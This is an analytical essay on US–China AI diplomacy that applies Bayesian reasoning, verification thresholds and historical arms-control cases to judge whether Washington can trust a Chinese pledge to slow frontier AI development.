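Suppose that after an inspected match, the inspectors spend a year in Chinese laboratories and report no violation. That would be stronger evidence that China is keeping the pledge than that it is sincere. The inspectors would wrongly accuse 5 per cent of complying governments and miss 40 per cent of cheaters. After a clean report, the cheaters' share would fall from 11 per cent to 5, but the sincere share would rise only from 49 per cent to 52, because temporary compliers pass inspections as easily as sincere governments.

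Without inspectors, the official knows only that she hasn't noticed a breach, not whether there was one. The seven quiet years between the Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention and the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk should have changed Western beliefs very little, since a secret programme would have been quiet too.

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studied how governments judged their rivals' intentions in the 1930s and the Cold War, makes the same distinction. Observers who change their minds when a rival signs an arms treaty are responding to its decision to agree, while those who wait until it has scrapped the weapons are responding to its loss of military power. Some observers do neither. American intelligence agencies thought that the INF Treaty did not reduce the Soviet Union's ability to wage nuclear war, even though it eliminated many missiles.

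### What a refusal would have shown

If a match raises the probability that Beijing is sincere, a refusal must lower it. Under the original assumptions, 630 of the 1,000 governments would refuse to admit inspectors, and 120 of those would be sincere. A refusal would therefore lower the official's estimate from 30 per cent to 19 per cent.

She can check her figures by averaging the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities. She expected a 37 per cent chance of ending at 49 per cent and a 63 per cent chance of ending at 19 per cent, which averages to 30 per cent, where she started. The average must always match her starting estimate, because if she expected on average to end up more trusting, she should already be more trusting before Beijing replies.

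A common mistake is to treat either response from Beijing as support for what one already believes. An optimist may take a match as proof of good faith but blame a refusal on insulting terms, while a pessimist may take a refusal as proof of hostility but dismiss a match as cunning.

But a match and a refusal needn't change the official's estimate by the same amount. If only 6 per cent of sincere governments, 1 per cent of cheaters and 5 per cent of temporary compliers would accept, a match would raise her probability that Beijing is sincere to 49 per cent, while a refusal would lower it only to 29. So the optimist can reasonably disregard a refusal if he said beforehand that almost any Chinese government would refuse those terms.

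The safest course is to write the percentages down before Beijing answers, because afterwards it is too easy to decide that a cheater would obviously have agreed. CSET recommends that policymakers include costly signals in tabletop exercises, in which officials rehearse a crisis, to clarify their assumptions. Such an exercise would be a good time to write down the estimates and to find out whether colleagues who seem to disagree about China are actually disagreeing about inspections.

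### Lima and Shenzhen

Washington can ask how much more likely a sincere government would have been than an insincere one to agree to each of the Lima and Shenzhen understandings, even though neither involved matching a conditional pledge.

Xi's agreement in Lima to keep nuclear weapons under human control should hardly change an official's estimate of whether he would hold back DeepSeek in return for American restraint. Any Chinese leader would want people to control his nuclear weapons, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and an official who began at 30 per cent should have stayed there. A refusal would have been alarming, but mainly as evidence about nuclear command.

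The Shenzhen understanding is harder to assess because outsiders have only Bessent's account of it, which Beijing had not confirmed by late November. If it only requires an officer to glance at a machine's recommendation, both sincere and insincere counterparts would accept it, so the likelihood ratio is again about 1.

Suppose instead that the pledge requires an officer to consider every strike, which would slow China's army somewhat. A sincere government might accept that 50 per cent of the time and an insincere one 40 per cent, since outsiders would rarely see a breach. The likelihood ratio would be 1.25, and the official's estimate that Beijing is sincere would rise from 30 per cent to 35. But she should also count Beijing's silence. If a sincere government that had accepted would keep quiet about it 60 per cent of the time and an insincere one 75 per cent, the silence has a ratio of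 0.8 and returns her estimate to 30 per cent.

Other guesses would leave her estimate a few points higher or lower. It would still be an estimate about military AI, and a government could be willing to keep officers involved in air strikes while racing to build the world's best model.

### How leaders and intelligence services update

Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how officials judge other governments in practice, which is not by ruling out hypothetical types of government one by one. The three cases were British judgments of Nazi Germany, and American judgments of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and during Reagan's second term.

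Reagan still thought the Soviet Union was expansionist in early 1987. Gorbachev's acceptance of the American proposal on intermediate-range missiles helped change his mind that year. In 1988 the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's plans for competitive elections largely completed that change for him and for his secretary of state, George Shultz. Caspar Weinberger, who was secretary of defense until late 1987, saw the same events and did not change his mind. In 1990 he wrote that Gorbachev had given the Americans exactly the missile treaty they had sought for seven years, and that this did not mean Moscow had abandoned its aggressive designs.

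Weinberger might have been following Bayes' rule from a very low starting point. An official who gave Beijing a 1 per cent chance of being sincere, and kept the other original assumptions, would reach only about 9 per cent after an inspected match and a renewal. To an observer, that would look like a refusal to update. But Yarhi-Milo found that Weinberger treated Gorbachev's concessions as irrelevant to the question, which amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1. It is hard to believe he would have thought a Soviet refusal equally irrelevant.

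John Foster Dulles is the best-known example of this habit because of a 1962 case study by the political scientist Ole Holsti. Dulles, for instance, credited Western toughness for the Soviet signature on the Austrian treaty, an explanation that gave him no reason to think better of the Soviet government.

Doves also discount evidence that contradicts their view of an adversary. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Carter said it had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more dramatically than anything else during his time in office. But his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called the invasion an aberration and continued to think Moscow was merely opportunistic.

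Nevile Henderson, Britain's ambassador in Berlin, named his test in advance. In July 1937 he wrote that he was disinclined to believe in German aggression against Britain unless Germany went back on the 1935 naval agreement, which limited its fleet in proportion to Britain's. If it did, he thought its intentions would be "quite certain". It was reasonable to treat a breach as a sign of aggression, but compliance was weak evidence of peaceful intent, because a Germany that meant to fight later could stay within the limit while it was still building ships. Germany occupied Austria in 1938 and Prague in 1939 before it renounced the agreement.

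Leaders also gave much weight to personal impressions. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote that he seemed "a man who could be relied upon". Reagan trusted Gorbachev partly because he liked him. Yarhi-Milo doesn't try to establish which leaders judged correctly, but the two cases suggest that an insincere leader is about as likely to be charming as a sincere one. An American president who comes home from a summit convinced of Xi's sincerity may be right, but he shouldn't base that belief on how Xi came across in person.

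Intelligence services had a different weakness. They mostly inferred intentions from weapons, which they were good at counting. American agencies still treated Gorbachev's concessions as tactics in 1988, after Reagan and Shultz had changed their minds, and did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they published an estimate that still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

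If the same habit carries over to AI, American agencies would judge a Chinese match by counting chips and data centres. That would help them notice a government that was complying temporarily while preparing to leave the pledge. But a sincere government that doubted American promises might also build data centres, so the agencies would need to give the count its own likelihood ratio.

### What experiments show

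Archives can't show what an official would have believed if the rival had acted differently, so researchers use experiments to study how signals change beliefs. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun 2019) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to update after a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least, so the signal pushed opinions further apart.

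Some widening is compatible with Bayes' rule. In the table of assumptions, an official who starts at 30 per cent gains 19 points from an inspected match, while one who starts at 10 per cent gains 9, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to 30 even though both have moved towards trust. Kertzer and colleagues attribute what they found to motivated scepticism, in which people dismiss evidence that conflicts with what they already believe. On either explanation, a Chinese sacrifice would do most to persuade the Americans who already favoured a deal, which is awkward for Washington.

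*Quick on the Draw*, another survey experiment, found that Americans thought a country was being aggressive when it mobilised a small part of its army, but didn't think it was being conciliatory when it withdrew even a large part. A suspicious training run might therefore undo the good impression left by a year of clean inspections. It could be sensible to discount friendly acts somewhat, since an insincere government has more reason to fake them than hostile ones, but a withdrawal large enough to weaken an attack should be some evidence of good intentions.

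Yoder and Haynes ran the experiment closest to the calculations above, to test Kydd's two-round model of reassurance. Their 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, played 24 to 43 games per session in a laboratory at Purdue University. The experimenters privately gave each player the payoffs of either a sincere government ("benign") or an insincere one ("hostile"). They told both players the chance that the other was benign (one in three, one in two or two in three), and varied the first-round stakes from a fifth of the second-round stakes to double them. After the first round, each player guessed the other's type, earning 50 cents if right, and said how confident they were.

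The experimenters therefore knew which players were benign, whereas nobody knows whether Beijing is. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, benign players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals. When it was worth double, they sent nearly 85 per cent. If about half the players were benign to begin with, the likelihood ratio for cooperation as evidence of a benign player was less than 1.5 at the lowest stakes and more than 5 at the highest. Players' trust also rose more after cooperation in a high-stakes first round than in a low-stakes one.

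With the best choice of stakes, just over 40 per cent of benign pairs cooperated in the second round. Even when both players knew the other was probably benign, the figure peaked at 54 per cent.

Yoder and Haynes attribute some of this to excessive pessimism. When benign players could expect to earn more by cooperating in the first round, they still didn't cooperate 43 per cent of the time. These wary players also learned less from their partners' actions. When a partner cooperated, their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for players who had cooperated themselves. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the more cooperative players.

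A player who expected the worst therefore earned less and judged less accurately. Students playing for a dollar may not show how ministers would behave, and Yoder and Haynes allow that real policymakers might be more rational. Policymakers would also have far more at stake if they trusted the wrong government, and unlike the students, they would not be told after each decision whether they had judged correctly.

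## Whether Washington needs to know Beijing's motives

In May 2026, as the two governments planned their AI talks, Senator Richard Blumenthal said he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner", according to Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?*. His worry is reasonable, but people often make bargains without trust. A bank gives mortgages to strangers whose honesty it can't judge, because it can take their houses if they stop paying. If Washington could enforce a pledge as well as a bank can enforce a mortgage, Beijing's reasons for accepting would hardly matter.

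Before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV made a similar demand of the Americans. According to the Center for American Progress, a CCTV post said that the United States must first prove that any rules would be "equally effective against its own companies", and suggested third-party audits. Beijing would find an audit useful even if it had no idea what the Americans really wanted.

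### How confident Washington has to be

If Washington gains G from a kept bargain and loses L from a broken one, and k is the chance that Beijing keeps the bargain, then accepting a match is worth kG − (1 − k)L on average. This is above zero only when k is greater than L/(G + L), which was Washington's threshold for accepting.

With a G of 3 and an L of 6, Washington needs to be more than 67 per cent confident that Beijing will keep its word. Suppose the loss of 6 builds up evenly over a year in which China races and the United States doesn't. If inspectors always discover a breach after three months, Washington loses only 1.5, and the threshold falls to 33 per cent. An official who put the chance at 40 per cent could then accept, even though she expected a breach.

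Real inspections would help less. Inspectors might miss 40 per cent of breaches, which would raise the average loss to 3.3. They might also see American secrets, a loss of 1 for Washington whether or not Beijing complied.

| | Gain if Beijing keeps the bargain | Loss if it doesn't | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No inspections** | 3 | 6 | 67% |
| **Inspectors find every breach within three months** | 3 | 1.5 | 33% |
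| **They miss 40% of breaches** | 3 | 3.3 | 52% |
| **They find every breach but expose secrets worth 1** | 2 | 2.5 | 56% |

Washington needs to be confident that Beijing will keep the bargain, and Beijing might do that without being sincere. Of the imaginary governments that admitted inspectors, only 49 per cent were sincere. But the temporary compliers would also keep the pledge while China was behind, so about nine in ten of the governments that admitted inspectors would keep it for now. On those figures, an official who needed 67 per cent confidence that Beijing would comply could accept a one-year pledge, even though Beijing was slightly more likely than not to be insincere. She would have to redo the estimate as China caught up.

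### Screening and constraining

Suppose ten bakers sign an agreement to close on Sundays, and all ten stay closed. If they are all churchgoers who would have closed anyway, the agreement only screened them, by attracting bakers who already wanted to close. If some wanted to open but feared the fine, the agreement constrained those bakers.

Political scientists have argued over whether treaties change how governments behave or mainly attract governments that would have complied anyway. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. Beth Simmons had earlier found that governments complied better after accepting this obligation. Von Stein concluded that the obligation itself had little effect, and that the conditions that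 led governments to accept it explained most of their compliance.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other. When they compared governments that had accepted the obligation with similar ones that hadn't, they found an effect close to Simmons's original estimate. Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, later argued that all the statistical methods used until then had significant limitations.

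Currency rules offer limited guidance on AI, but the distinction between screening and constraining applies to any pledge. If a pledge screens well, Beijing's acceptance is good evidence that Beijing is sincere. Acceptance of a pledge that constrains well may be little evidence of Beijing's motives, but Washington can expect Beijing to comply for as long as the penalties last. Ten years of Chinese compliance would look the same in both cases. Washington could find out why Beijing was complying by lifting the penalties, but that would be reckless if the penalties were the reason.

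### A penalty that binds every type

In Patell and Guest's model, a penalty for breaking a promise of restraint constrains both types of American government if the penalty is at least as large as what the aggressive type would gain by exploiting its AI advantage. If that gain is 3, a penalty of 4 leaves the aggressive government 1 worse off for breaking its promise than for keeping it. A restrained government does not want to break the promise. Both types therefore promise restraint and keep their word, and neither incurs the penalty.

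Both kinds of government act the same way (a pooling equilibrium), so the rival learns nothing about which kind it faces. But the rival doesn't need to know, because both kinds will leave it alone.

In Patell and Guest's model, a government that makes no promise is attacked. Beijing would be freer to refuse, because it would only face a continued race. The cheater in the invented example would lose 1 by complying, so it would refuse a pledge it couldn't break profitably. Other insincere governments might accept such a pledge and comply, because they would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Either outcome would suit Washington, since any government that accepted would have good reason to comply.

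This depends on the penalty staying large enough and on someone being willing to impose it. Patell and Guest doubt that it would stay large enough, because the gains from an overwhelming lead in AI could exceed anything a government would agree to put at stake. Willingness to impose it is a problem for Washington too. If the penalty were trade sanctions, an American president who had just negotiated tariff cuts might prefer to call a breach a misunderstanding.

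Motives also matter when inspectors can't judge how well a promise is kept. A company that resents testing its models for dangerous abilities can run every required test and avoid looking hard at the results. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for this reason that safety work won't succeed as "a half-hearted concession made to another country". A limit on training runs has the same effect even if a company obeys it reluctantly, so a pledge to limit something that inspectors can count would depend less on Beijing's sincerity than a pledge to be careful.

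### When preferences change

Even if Washington read Beijing's type perfectly, that reading could become out of date. Patell and Guest point out that new people take office and that leaders change their aims, perhaps because dominance has come within reach. No signal Beijing sent when it signed a pledge could reveal a later change of mind.

They add this risk to their model as p, the chance that a restrained American government later becomes aggressive. The rival can fight now and lose c, or it can wait. If it waits and the United States turns on it, it loses a larger amount, V. Its average loss from waiting is pV, so it should wait only if p is no greater than c/V. If the rival would lose 5 by fighting and 20 by being crushed, it should wait only if the chance that American intentions will change is 25 per cent or less.

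Washington's alternative to trusting Beijing is to keep racing. In the example above, Washington would forgo the gain of 3 from a kept bargain by racing, so c is 3. If Beijing broke the bargain, Washington would forgo that gain and lose a further 6, so V is 9. Washington can therefore tolerate a one-in-three chance that Beijing will turn against the pledge, which is the 67 per cent threshold expressed as a risk. If inspections reduced L to 1.5, V would fall to 4.5 and the tolerable risk would rise to two in three.

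Small yearly risks can add up to more than the tolerable one-in-three chance. If Beijing had a 5 per cent chance of changing course each year, the cumulative chance would pass one in three in the eighth year. At 10 per cent a year, it would do so in the fourth. These figures assume that Beijing is certain to keep the pledge under its present leaders. An official who was only 80 per cent sure of that could tolerate no more than a 17 per cent chance of a later change.

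These sums are too harsh because they count a pledge that breaks after seven years as a total loss, although seven years of slower development might be most of what Washington wanted. They also leave out the chance that preferences change for the better. A Chinese government that signed insincerely might come to want the limit after an AI accident of its own.

American preferences also change with scheduled elections. The two governments held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). A Chinese official would have good reason to apply the same test to an American promise.

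### Many institutions in Beijing

Chinese institutions also disagree with one another, so it may be unclear whose preferences a matched pledge reveals. Asia Society concludes that China's negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most, because the foreign ministry, which represents China in AI talks, lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the bodies that run Chinese AI. The Cyberspace Administration clears generative AI services for release, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans investment and computing infrastructure. The army has its own network of local groups that look for commercial breakthroughs it could use.

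Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads the AI dialogue and the trade talks for China, has more power than a diplomat, because he also oversees finance and has allies inside the planning commission. But another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, is responsible for the national science and technology programme, and Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, sits on the commission that oversees the cyberspace regulators. If He Lifeng announced a matching pledge, it might mostly show that trade officials wanted a deal.

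Suppose that keeping the pledge required the cooperation of four institutions, each 90 per cent likely to go along. If they decided independently, the chance that all four would cooperate would be 66 per cent, just short of the threshold without inspections. That is probably too pessimistic, because Xi can give all four the same order, though they might not obey it. Asia Society reports that technology companies resisted when China's National Data Administration tried to list the data they hold, because they wanted to protect a valuable asset. They would have at least as much reason to hide a promising training run.

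This makes it harder to enforce the pledge as well as to infer Beijing's motives. Threatening to cut off Alibaba's overseas chips might deter Alibaba but have little effect on an army laboratory. The penalty for a breach has to hurt whoever would decide to break the pledge, or hurt Xi enough that he makes the others comply.

Beijing would have similar trouble with Washington. The American testing centre, CAISI, has the government's deepest expertise in evaluating frontier models, but it can't stop a company from releasing one, and its agreements with companies are voluntary. Asia Society thinks neither government has yet combined technical knowledge with political authority well enough to carry out a serious agreement. If so, both governments could make an agreement sincerely and still fail to keep it.

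### Four recommendations for Washington

The Center for American Progress thinks self-interest is enough for serious talks about slowing AI if both governments understand how dangerous losing control would be. It wants them to set up an emergency line, define what counts as a genuine security threat, and form a working group on pacing AI development. It also wants both to publish their research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and control (keeping systems within limits if they don't).

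The case for acting without knowing Beijing's motives is strongest for publishing research. The Center for American Progress argues that even if China published nothing in return, Chinese developers might use the American work to make their own models safer, which would benefit Americans too. L, the loss to the United States if China doesn't reciprocate, would then be zero or even negative. But the United States would lose if it alone kept to a slowdown. Two governments could both want an agreement because they understood the danger of a race, yet each could still prefer to break it. Self-interest is enough to start talks, but the agreement would also need penalties that gave each side an interest in keeping it.

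The R Street Institute accepts the case for talks but fears they will drift into binding limits, especially because finance ministries are used to negotiating measurable commitments and will want something to announce at a summit. It blames the failure of the naval and biological weapons treaties on two problems: compliance was hard to verify, and the penalties for breaking the rules were weak. In a field with both problems, the country that keeps its word loses, and no assessment of Beijing's character is reliable enough to justify that risk.

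That is a good argument against signing a pledge that nobody can check, but it doesn't cover every limit on AI, because negotiators can partly fix both weaknesses, as they did in the INF Treaty. R Street Institute also says much about L and very little about G. If a kept bargain were worth nothing, the threshold would be 100 per cent and Washington should never sign. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled race could end in disaster would put G much higher and would count a refusal to sign as a risk too.

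In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings), MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the dialogue should be an exchange between technical experts, not a negotiation. The experts would compare how they test models and reduce risks, and each government would then do whatever it thought wise, without making its restraint depend on the other's. They take the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as their model, because Biden and Xi had to negotiate only when and where to announce it. They would put off red lines and release restrictions until the two governments had rebuilt some trust.

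They borrow the idea of parallel action from Sheehan, who thinks trust between the two governments is "both unrealistic and unnecessary". He wants each side to gain confidence in the other's understanding of the risks. He says dialogue often shows whether officials who claim to take a danger seriously have put real thought and effort into it. That would help Washington spot a well-meaning government that didn't know how to keep its promise, but it would be less useful for spotting a cheater, whose scientists might understand the risks perfectly.

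Parallel action also can't produce a restraint that each government would accept only if the other did, so even two sincere governments could go on racing. MacCarthy and Schonander might answer that a failed negotiation would destroy a useful exchange between experts, which is a fair reason to start modestly. The understandings of 2024–2026 have roughly followed their approach, and none has slowed frontier development. Sheehan concedes that parallel action "might well prove insufficient".

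Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, wants an agreement that limits both countries, but not yet. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written just before the May summit, he argues that Beijing would neither accept a meaningful limit now nor keep one. He recalls that the Americans sent technical experts to the Geneva talks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He wants Washington to tighten those controls first, until the American lead has grown from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks Beijing might then accept limits on itself in exchange for even modest limits on the United States, and would comply for fear that superior American AI would catch it cheating.

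McGuire's argument is about enforcement, since he expects Beijing's situation to change but not its character. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that other specialists disagree about whether safety talks call for tighter or looser chip controls. Tsinghua CISS warns that a cycle of restrictions by both sides could undermine the dialogue. Pressure would also give a sincere Chinese government more reason to think the Americans wanted dominance. With a two-year lead, Washington might see no need to limit itself at all.

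McGuire's plan would also take time. Even if Chinese progress stopped, an eight-month lead would take ten months to grow to 18 months. He estimates that AI models double in capability every four months, so the best American models would be more than five times as capable by the time the negotiations he wants could begin. He could reply that a bargain Beijing means to break isn't worth having sooner. That is a strong answer if inspections are weak, but if inspectors could find a breach within three months, Washington could reasonably try a bargain now with a government it didn't trust.
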